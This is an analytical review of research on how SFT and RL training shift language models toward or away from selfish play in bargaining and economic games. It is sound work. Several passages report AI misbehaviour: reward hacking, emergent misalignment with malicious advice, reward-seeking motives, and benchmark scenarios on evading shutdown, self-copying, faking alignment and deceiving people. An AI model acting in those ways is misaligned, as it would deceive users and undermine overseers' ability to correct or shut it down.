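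The seller names a price first, then the buyer and seller take turns for up to ten rounds. Each model's prompt included instructions to maximize its gain and recommended tactics such as an aggressive opening offer, so models that bargained hard in this experiment were partly following instructions.

For the SFT stage, Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 haggle with itself and trained Qwen3 to imitate a filtered set of the transcripts. They then trained that model with GRPO against GPT-4.1. The table calls Qwen3 before this training the "starting model" because their term for it, "base", usually means something else.

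They tested every checkpoint against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini; o3-mini was not used as an opponent in training. Each row covers 400 negotiations in which both sides could gain. The last column is the product of the first two, roughly the share a model captured when failed negotiations count as zero.

| Role and opponent | Deals reached: start / SFT / RL (%) | Share of gain per deal (%) | Share over all negotiations (%) |
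|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, GPT-4.1 | 70 / 86 / 70 | 22 / 41 / 20 | 16 / 35 / 14 |
| 8B buyer, o3-mini | 67 / 79 / 70 | 11 / 36 / 12 | 7 / 29 / 8 |
| 8B seller, GPT-4.1 | 80 / 70 / 78 | 33 / 61 / 32 | 26 / 43 / 25 |
| 8B seller, o3-mini | 70 / 57 / 69 | 25 / 65 / 26 | 17 / 37 / 18 |
| 14B buyer, GPT-4.1 | 97 / 72 / 96 | 23 / 45 / 22 | 23 / 32 / 21 |
| 14B buyer, o3-mini | 95 / 64 / 94 | 13 / 37 / 13 | 12 / 24 / 12 |
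| 14B seller, GPT-4.1 | 97 / 49 / 99 | 39 / 58 / 40 | 38 / 29 / 40 |
| 14B seller, o3-mini | 95 / 41 / 96 | 33 / 61 / 38 | 31 / 25 / 36 |

After SFT, the models captured 18 to 40 points more of the gain in each deal, but they reached fewer deals in six of the eight rows. The 14B seller failed to reach a deal in more than half of its negotiations, although a profitable price existed in all of them. The 8B buyer is the exception, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest that it started as such a weak negotiator that SFT mainly taught it to haggle coherently.

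RL reversed both changes. The 14B model again closed between 93.5% and 99% of deals, and its share per deal fell back. Fourteen of the 16 deal rates and shares in the first two columns ended within about two points of their starting values.

### How the reward produced more deals

The reward for each negotiation was

R = 0.5 × valid messages + 0.5 × working code + 0.5 × consistency + share of the gain.

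Models made their offers by writing short pieces of code, and the first two terms are the fractions of messages and of code that worked. The consistency term penalizes a model for accepting a worse deal than one it has already refused, or for making an offer worse than one its opponent has already rejected. The last term is the model's share of the gain if there is a deal and zero otherwise.

Bergemann and colleagues say that SFT teaches the model to hold out for good terms and RL teaches it to close the deal. They attribute this to the payoffs, since closing a deal can earn a positive share, while walking away always earns zero.

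The last term also gives zero for a losing deal, the same as for walking away. For example, if a seller's minimum is $1,100 and the buyer will pay at most $850, selling at $850 loses $250 but still earns a reward of zero. When no profitable deal existed, the 8B seller still made a deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before SFT, 0.5% after SFT and 4% again after RL. Against o3-mini, the rate went from 4% to 0.25% and then to 6.5%. Some of the RL model's deals therefore lost it money, so it had not simply become greedier.

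But the explanation fits only part of the table. The last term rewards the model's average share of the gain over all negotiations, so the reward doesn't favor closing a deal at any price. A seller who can get 30% of the gain for certain earns as much on average by holding out for 60% with an even chance of success. RL raised the 14B seller's average share against GPT-4.1 from 29% to 40%, so that model had been holding out too much and RL corrected it. In the other six rows, the average share fell after RL, which a reward for that share can't explain by itself.

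The rest of the reward might explain the 8B buyer's fall from 35% to 14% against GPT-4.1. The fall lowered its reward by about 0.21, while the consistency term is worth up to 0.5. A model that agrees quickly has fewer chances to make an inconsistent offer. It is also less likely to exceed the transcript length limit, which sets the whole reward to zero. About 3% of negotiations did so early in training.

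GRPO can strengthen these side effects because it rescales the differences in reward within each group of eight attempts. In the roughly 35% of negotiations without a profitable deal, the last term is zero for every attempt, so GRPO reinforces attempts based only on working code and consistent offers. Bergemann and colleagues don't report how each term changed during training, so it isn't clear how much this mattered.

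It is also odd that two opposing influences would cancel out so precisely across two model sizes, two roles and two opponents. The same pattern would appear if the RL checkpoints had not been built on the SFT ones. Bergemann and colleagues say that they were, but their account of training is hard to reconcile with their tests. They report that deals outside a model's price limit fell from over 30% to under 5% early in RL, yet in the tests neither the starting models nor the SFT models made such deals more than 4% of the time. Training and testing may have used different sampling settings or ways of counting these deals. Applying RL directly to the starting model, and testing checkpoints throughout the run, would help settle this.

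A bargainer can sometimes hold out for a better price and still close deals. In a separate tournament between five commercial models, o3 captured the largest share in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller, and also reached the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions. Bergemann and colleagues also cite Green and Plunkett, who used eBay data to train a bargaining program that wasn't a language model. It outperformed people by opening more aggressively and haggling longer. Since a reward for profit can produce hard bargaining, the softer bargaining after RL probably reflects details of this reward and this training run.

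Bergemann and colleagues propose that future training explicitly penalize deals beyond a model's limit, include more varied opponents, and reward the model first for respecting its limit and only later for seeking a larger share.

### Economics exercises and equilibrium play

Training can also change how a model plays games even when it isn't rewarded for playing them. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that already wrote long chains of thought. They collected 1,800 training questions on topics such as game theory, biases in decision-making and logical inference. A larger model, QwQ-32B, answered 868 of them correctly, and its chains of thought became the SFT examples. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on all 1,800 questions, rewarding correct answers in the right format. On 300 new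 questions, the model answered 145 correctly before training, 179 after SFT and 186 after GRPO.

They next had each checkpoint play ten games against itself, 20 times each, and counted how often the players reached a Nash equilibrium.

| Games | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Wait-Go | 25% | 70% | 65% |
| Three other simultaneous games | 25% | 22% | 30% |
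| Five sequential games | 79% | 78% | 86% |
| All ten | 59% | 63% | 69% |

The total gain of 9.5 points is about 2.6 times its standard error if the trials are independent, so it is probably real. Either of the separate gains from SFT and RL could be due to chance. The whole improvement in simultaneous games after SFT came from one game, Wait-Go.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model a transferable "equilibrium prior", a general tendency toward equilibrium play. This is plausible, but the games were closer to the training data than "transferable" implies. Some of the training exercises were about equilibria in payoff tables, so although playing games is a real step beyond solving them in written exercises, the model had already practiced the kind of reasoning that the test scored.

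The results are also weak evidence of whether the model became more selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the starting model already reached mutual defection in 19 of 20 trials, so economics training could hardly reduce cooperation further. In other games, moving toward equilibrium can mean cooperating more. In the stag hunt, a relative of the assurance game, equilibrium play rose from 50% to 60%, and one of the game's equilibria is for both players to join the hunt.

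Zhou and colleagues also had the checkpoints play ten competitive games against GPT-4o mini. The average win rate rose from 49% to 53% after SFT and 56% after RL, but with only ten trials per game, the increase could easily be due to chance. In the negotiation game, the model's wins rose from seven in ten to nine. The model never won at Nim, a game with a simple mathematical solution, before or after training.

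It is unclear whether the economics exercises were necessary. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model without this kind of reasoning training, reached equilibrium 35% of the time, 24 points below the starting model's rate before the exercises. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that learning to reason at length may matter more than learning economics. Training another copy of the starting model on the same number of mathematics problems would test this.

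### What spreads beyond the trained task

In the haggling experiment, SFT taught the models a skill that also worked against opponents that weren't in the training examples, but the models lost it during RL. Against o3-mini, the 8B buyer's share of the gain on items in the lowest price range rose from 1.8% before training to 31.5% after SFT. Buyers' shares also became more even across cheap and expensive items, which suggests that the models had learned to scale their offers to the price instead of memorizing particular amounts.

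In research on other skills, RL has generalized better than SFT. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared methods of training Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Models trained with RL generalized well to other subjects, while those trained with SFT often lost general abilities. Neither method generalizes reliably in every setting, and transferring a skill is different from transferring a willingness to take more from others.

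Jiao and colleagues' result is closer to a change in what a model prefers. It most resembles a finding in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). In research of this kind, models that learned to write insecure code also began to give malicious advice and claim that humans should be enslaved. Betley and colleagues found some of the mechanisms behind this but say much remains unresolved.

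However, a model can learn to pursue reward where that is easy without behaving worse in general. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned through RL to exploit flaws in their reward. They sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but otherwise their behavior changed very little.

One possible reason for the difference is that defecting takes points from a partner, whereas exploiting a flawed test has no obvious victim. If so, telling the model during training that its partner is a simple program should make selfish play less likely to spread to the dictator game. Telling the model that the goal is to maximize its points might also help, since it would then be following instructions by playing selfishly. Neither experiment appears in Jiao and colleagues' abstract.

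*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reports that RL on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits improved models' behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training scenarios. The spread of selfish behavior that Jiao and colleagues found may thus be one case of a general effect of RL on social behavior.

Jiao and colleagues' experiment rewarded taking points from a partner, so the shift toward selfishness there is not evidence that rewarding correct math answers would have the same effect. Mathematical RL, which involves no payoffs from other players, had less predictable effects on cooperation in DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade.

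### From small models to large ones

The trained models in the haggling and economics experiments have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Even within that range, size seems to matter, although differences in training may explain the result instead. RL brought back money-losing deals in the 8B seller, but the 14B seller made them in at most 0.25% of negotiations where no profitable price existed. During RL, Bergemann and colleagues updated all of the 8B model's weights, but for the 14B model they updated less than 1% as many parameters. They also set the penalty for drifting from the SFT checkpoint ten times higher for the 8B model.

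*Echo Chamber* (2025) found in controlled experiments that RL amplified patterns already present in the pretraining data, and that models of different sizes settled on different kinds of output even when trained on the same data. A small model that becomes a hard bargainer or a defector may therefore be amplifying a pattern that a larger model would not. The experiments still support using small models to study how RL works, but not assuming that a particular behavior will carry over to larger models.

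Commercial training also mixes many rewards, and their order may matter. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes testing this by training one copy of an open-weight model to respect a rule of conduct and then rewarding it only for completing tasks, and training another copy in the reverse order. The experiment would then raise the value of completing the task beyond anything in training and measure whether each copy still follows the rule. Adding the dictator game to those tests would show whether early training on human feedback also protects a model's willingness to share.

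## What the shifts show about where acquisitive behavior comes from

Of these researchers, only Jiao and colleagues changed a single stage of training and then measured giving in the dictator game. Most others compared finished models or measured something less closely tied to taking money.

| Comparison | Measure | Direction of the shift | Does it isolate training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: base, SFT and aligned checkpoints in seven lineages | Cooperation in repeated games | Down on average, up in some lineages | Largely, though each checkpoint also plays different opponents |
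| Liu and colleagues: seven Nemotron-Cascade checkpoints | Cooperation in one-shot and repeated games | Down after SFT, mixed after RLHF, up after instruction-following RL | Largely, in one lineage |
| Shapira and colleagues: base and post-trained models | Correlation with people's choices | Down in repeated games, up for lotteries | Post-training as a whole, not its stages |
| Wang and colleagues: chat models and people | Gifts in the dictator game | Three of four models give more | No |
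| Li and Shirado: models with and without reasoning | Giving and contributions | Down with reasoning, by very different amounts | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: chat and reasoning models | Contributions with optional punishment | Lower in reasoning models | No |
| Henning and colleagues: chat models and people | Share prices | Closer to the share's value | No |
| Saxena and colleagues: Qwen3-14B with reasoning on and off | Price bubbles | From no runs to every run | No, the weights are the same |
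| Bergemann and colleagues: Qwen3 before and after training on haggling | Share of the gain per deal | Up after SFT, back down after RL | Yes, but the reward had several parts |
| Zhou and colleagues: one model before and after economics exercises | Nash equilibrium play | Slightly up | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues: one model before and after RL on its own payoff | Gifts and other measures of selfishness | More selfish | Yes, but the abstract mentions no control runs |

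The widest gaps between models and people come from finished products, where training is only one of many possible causes. The comparisons that isolate training mostly use small models, and their results differ in direction. Several rows measure how accurately a model predicts people or prices a share, which isn't acquisitive behavior because neither task involves taking anything from anyone.

When a model does keep or take more, there are three likely explanations. They predict different things about the checkpoints of a single lineage.

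| Source of the behavior | Base checkpoint | Preference-tuned checkpoint | Reasoning-trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Keeps about as often as people in similar texts, with a similar spread | Plays a considerate character by default, but can still play a selfish one | Keeps most in games that resemble textbook exercises |
| The training reward | Doesn't consistently pursue points | Shares or keeps according to what raters preferred, with less variation | Keeps more as training goes on, even without a stated goal |
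| A payoff goal in the prompt | Responds weakly to the goal | Pursues the goal, and stops when the prompt changes it | Does the same, but works out more reliably what the goal requires |

### Imitation of people

The text that a base model learns from includes philanthropists, haggling traders and students solving game theory problems. When the model continues a prompt, it has to give some weight to each kind of person who might have written the next line. Its probability of keeping the money is then

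P(keep | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(keep | character).

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of playing a selfish character, who keeps everything 90% of the time, and a 70% chance of playing a generous one, who keeps everything 10% of the time. The model then keeps everything 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the time. That is close to the 36% of people in Engel's meta-analysis who do the same, though the model has no preference of its own about money. If this explanation is right, later training mainly changes which character the model plays by default.

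Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, ran an early test of how easily one model switches between characters. Before each game, they gave three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 an altruistic role such as "selfless philanthropist", a selfish role such as "shrewd businessperson", or, as a control, a neutral role or none. On a scale from 0 to 1, average cooperation in the dictator game was 0.44 with altruistic roles, 0.18 in the control condition and 0.05 with selfish roles.

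The roles mattered less in a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where the averages were 0.67, 0.56 and 0.41. Even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate there if the partner reciprocates, as two of the four scripted partners did. With altruistic roles, the latest version of GPT-3.5 cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever the partner did, while the earlier versions cooperated less with uncooperative partners.

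However, the prompt also told the model to make decisions consistent with its role, so the results show both that GPT-3.5 knew how selfish people play and that it could follow an instruction to be selfish. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* extends this work by conditioning models on how much weight a person gives to others' welfare.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism behind generous and selfish play inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a post-trained model. They gave it two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The generous persona gave away 49.1% of the money and the selfish persona 22.1%. With neither word in the prompt, the model gave 46.4%, so its default is close to its generous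 persona. The selfish persona gave only a little less than the 28% average for people in Engel's meta-analysis.

Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what changed inside the model. These are separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers selected 2,048 features that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one across nine pairs of wordings, then reran the generous prompt with some of those features set to their values from the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of about 330 features that were especially active on reasoning problems lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the personas. Replacing those of the same number of other randomly chosen features from the selection lowered it by 0.6 points.

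In another test, the researchers represented the difference between the two personas as a direction in the model's internal activity, then shifted the activity along that direction in games that mentioned neither persona. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% when they shifted its activity toward the generous side and 2.8% when they shifted it the other way. The same intervention barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

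The "generous" direction may represent fairness more than kindness. In the dictator game, it moved gifts toward an even split, and in the ultimatum game, it raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A responder who only wanted to be kind to the proposer would accept lower offers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that features promoting words such as "equal" and "split" were mostly active on reasoning problems, while those promoting words such as "zero" and "minimal" were active on both reasoning and more intuitive tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that careful reasoning inherently leads to selfish choices. But many of the reasoning problems involve arithmetic, as splitting money does, so the activity of the "equal" and "split" features on them may have little to do with fairness. The researchers inferred the model's choice from its next-token probabilities, so the same features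 might not control a choice that follows a long chain of thought.

These two studies are good evidence that one post-trained model can play both generously and selfishly. They don't show where it learned to do so, because neither study tested a base model. Repeating the interventions on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would help answer this. If the model learned both kinds of play by imitating human text, the base version should already be capable of both.

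Existing results only partly support the idea that base models imitate people. Base models predict people's choices best in repeated games, as they should if they have learned how people play. But three of the seven that Liu and colleagues tested contribute almost every time, whatever the return. If that comes from copying or a label preference, their play is weak evidence of what they learned from people.

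### A disposition from the training reward

Training could also make a model acquisitive indirectly, by rewarding a habit that leads to taking. After reasoning RL, for example, a model might treat its points in a public goods game as a score to maximize and keep them, even though it was never rewarded for taking from other players.

The model might also come to care about the reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes such motives, including wanting a high reward for the current task and wanting to be deployed. Redwood considers these motives plausible because they are simple and generalize well across training.

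A model's choices in these games can hardly show whether it seeks reward, because the points in a game aren't the reward in training. A model that sought reward would choose whatever it expected a grader to approve of, which might be an even split in a dictator game and free-riding in a game that looks like an economics exam question.

It is easier to say what happens when training rewards sharing or keeping directly. As in ordinary RLHF, suppose the developer maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger β makes moving away more costly. The new probabilities that maximize this are

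new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. With only two choices, the formula follows in one step. Let p be the new probability of sharing and q the old one, and let sharing earn a reward s and keeping a reward k. The developer maximizes

p·s + (1 − p)·k − β [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

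p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((s − k)/β).

The reward therefore multiplies the odds of sharing by a constant. Suppose a base model shares 70% of the time, sharing earns a reward of 1, keeping earns 0, and β is 0.5. The multiplier is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. Sharing gets a weight of 0.7 × 7.39 = 5.17 and keeping stays at 0.3. The new model then shares 5.17/5.47 = 94.5% of the time. If keeping earns the reward instead, its weight becomes 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 against 0.7 for sharing, and the model keeps about 76% of the time.

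Depending on the reward, the same base model can learn to share reliably or to keep often. The result also depends on how often the model shares before training. A model that starts out sharing 99% of the time would keep only about 7% of the time after training with the same reward for keeping.

The formula also shows how a mild preference among raters could lead a chat model to give half almost every time. If an even split gets a reward 0.5 higher than other answers and β is 0.1, a model that started at 70% even splits would end at 99.7%. GPT-4o gave $50 every time, which is consistent with this effect but doesn't show that its training worked this way.

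The three explanations correspond to different parts of the formula. The base probability reflects imitation, exp(reward/β) is the effect of training, and both depend on the prompt. All three can therefore contribute to one choice, so a large shift after training doesn't rule out imitation.

### Where the formula stops applying

The formula gives the best possible result for prompts that the developer trains on, which real training usually doesn't reach. It also treats each prompt separately. Mathematical RL contains no public goods games, so it rewards neither contributing nor keeping money, and the formula alone predicts no change in that game. Yet DeepSeekMath's contributions fell from 36% to 4% during that stage. Rewards in the game itself would have had to favor keeping by about 2.6 times β to produce this fall. The change must have come from the weights that mathematics problems and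 games share, and the formula doesn't account for that kind of generalization.

Training rewards the whole answer, including the reasoning, so it can also increase keeping indirectly by favoring a style of reasoning that tends to lead to it. Suppose analytical answers end in keeping 80% of the time and quick ones 20%. If training raises the share of analytical answers from 30% to 90%, keeping rises from 38% to 74%, even if keeping itself was never rewarded. This could happen in games if a model learns an analytical style on mathematics problems and also uses it when playing.

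The "base" in the formula is the checkpoint where the reward stage begins. This checkpoint is often an SFT model, so training on example answers has already changed the probabilities that the reward then multiplies.

Some developers run RL with a very small penalty or none, as Nemotron-Cascade's developers did in its RLHF stage. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward, however unlikely they were at first, so it sets no limit on how far reasoning RL of this kind can move a model. In practice, the starting probabilities still matter, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group of answers makes the result even harder to calculate.

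### What the training experiments support

The evidence that RL makes models acquisitive is stronger when training rewards taking, as in the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, than when it rewards correct answers. If reasoning RL usually created a lasting preference for points, Nemotron-Cascade and Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have cooperated less than they did.

Training can also produce self-interested play without using a reward, as it did in the haggling experiment when a model imitated another model's transcripts. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes how Chen, Hansen, Lu and a colleague fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few hundred synthetic examples. Each example gave a game's payoffs, the action a purely self-interested player would choose, and a rationale. Before this training, GPT-4o's choices hardly depended on the payoffs. Afterwards, the preferences the researchers estimated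 from its choices were closer to those of a self-interested player, and its actions better matched its beliefs about the other player.

The model was trained through supervised fine-tuning to imitate an economist's formula rather than ordinary people, so self-interested behavior after post-training doesn't necessarily come from RL. Many reasoning models first learn from other models' worked solutions, and their self-interested behavior could come from that stage.

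### A payoff goal in the prompt

In several of these experiments, the prompt asked for something close to the behavior being measured. Henning and colleagues told their traders to put total earnings first, Bergemann and colleagues recommended aggressive opening offers, and Liu and colleagues made long-run points the goal of their repeated games. A model can therefore look greedy just because it follows instructions well.

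Phelps and Russell told GPT-3.5 that the object of their dictator game was "to earn money for yourself", which may explain its low score of 0.18 in the control group. They cite an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 played more fairly than people, though the wording and payoffs were different. But when Phelps and Russell gave the model altruistic roles, it shared much more despite the same instruction to earn money.

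If compliance explains the shifts, post-trained checkpoints should respond more strongly than base models to changes in instructions. Liu and colleagues compared games announced as the final round with games that would probably continue and set long-run points as the goal. In the traveler's dilemma, the continuing version lowered the average claim by 8 points in base models, 11 in SFT models and 18 in aligned models, which fits this prediction. The effect also grew from stage to stage in the common-pool game, but not consistently in the other five games.

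Lowering claims in the traveler's dilemma is a poor way to earn points over the long run, because two players earn more when both keep claiming high amounts than when both keep claiming low ones. Post-trained models may respond more to an instruction without working out what it requires.

In the fine-tuning experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-4o originally had a "guilt" parameter, which measures how much a player dislikes having more than the other player, of 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested changed its average behavior only modestly, less than we would expect if it were following the instruction, and its choices still hardly depended on the payoffs.

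This may be consistent with the large effect of a single word on Llama's gifts. In a dictator game, a selfish player only has to keep the money. GPT-4o played sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, in which a selfish player also has to anticipate what the other player will do. The roles in Phelps and Russell's study likewise had a larger effect in the dictator game than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

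An instruction can also lead models to cooperate in acquisitive ways. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which two copies of GPT-4o repeatedly set prices for competing products, with instructions not to undermine profits. Without communicating, they drifted to the monopoly price and sometimes above it. Their cooperation came at their customers' expense, and prices above the monopoly level also reduced their own profits. The version fine-tuned to be self-interested settled at the monopoly price.

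Compliance is hardest to test when the prompt only implies a goal, as in Li and Shirado's games. Even asking a model to maximize the group's total might not show whether it keeps its points out of compliance. If it understood the payoffs and still kept its points, compliance couldn't explain the choice. If it contributed, it could still be acting from a learned habit of finding and maximizing the score, because the new instruction makes the group's total the score.

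### How instrumental convergence differs

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, agents with very different final goals would all seek resources because resources help with most goals. An agent that cared only about proving theorems might take money to buy computing time. It would only need to plan well enough to see that the money was useful, even if it didn't imitate greedy people, hadn't learned to value points in training, and hadn't been told to make a profit.

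The instrumental convergence thesis is disputed even in theory. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites J. Dmitri Gallow's argument that agents with different goals may pursue different intermediate strategies.

A one-round game can't test the thesis if its points can't be used afterward. Keeping such points doesn't help an agent achieve its final goal, so an agent that wants money only as a means has no reason either to keep them or to give them away. If it keeps them anyway, something else must explain the choice, such as imitation, the instructions or a direct preference for points. A model that gives everything away in such a game might still take resources that it could use.

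Playing more rounds doesn't solve this if the points only add up to a final score. In the public goods game, each player gets a new unit every round and can't spend earlier earnings. Asset markets come closer because traders can use their cash to buy shares in later periods. But Henning and colleagues also made money the traders' final goal, so their experiment can't show whether a trader would seek it for some other purpose.

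A better test would give a model a goal that doesn't mention money and a budget shared with another team that also needs it. Suppose the model has to deliver 40 parcels at a cost of one unit each, and can take any amount from a shared fund of 100 units. An agent that wanted money only as a means would take about 40 units, or somewhat more if the costs were uncertain. It should behave similarly if the task were to translate documents at the same cost, and take nothing if the money could no longer buy anything. Wanting money only as a means wouldn't explain why a model kept taking money it couldn't use.

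### An indirect test in OLMo 3

Alparslan and colleagues tracked related behaviors through the training of OLMo 3 7B Think. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or higher counted as instrumental behavior. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

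| Checkpoint | Responses counted as instrumental | Average score | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 0.303 | 75% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 0.387 | 64% |
| Reasoning RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 0.420 | 55% |
| Reasoning RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 0.287 | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 0.224 | 88% |

The rate fell well below its SFT level, but it should have kept rising if reasoning RL steadily strengthened a drive toward such behavior. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after SFT.

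The early rise is less certain than the later fall. Between SFT and DPO, 18 responses became instrumental and 8 stopped being so, a difference that would arise by chance about 8% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. The peak at step 200 is well above the checkpoints on either side, but the two judges also agreed least there. From SFT to the final model, 13 responses stopped being instrumental and 3 became so, although the average score fell proportionally less than the share of responses above the threshold.

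Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers does little to encourage a model to deceive people or avoid shutdown, and may narrow its behavior to whatever earns that reward. Alternatively, the later checkpoints may have written longer chains of thought, so the test's limit of 1,024 tokens per response could have cut off more of their answers before they reached a plan.

Some scenarios also invite the behavior the benchmark counts. One is a request for a plan to deal with climate skeptics at a conference, including steps that people "may not immediately notice". Another gives the model the goal of maximizing productivity and includes a warning that its boss may replace it. A model can therefore score high by complying with the prompt. The benchmark also doesn't show what a low-scoring model would do with real tools and something to gain. None of the six categories concerns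 money, so the decline in OLMo 3 doesn't show whether reasoning RL made the model less likely to take money.
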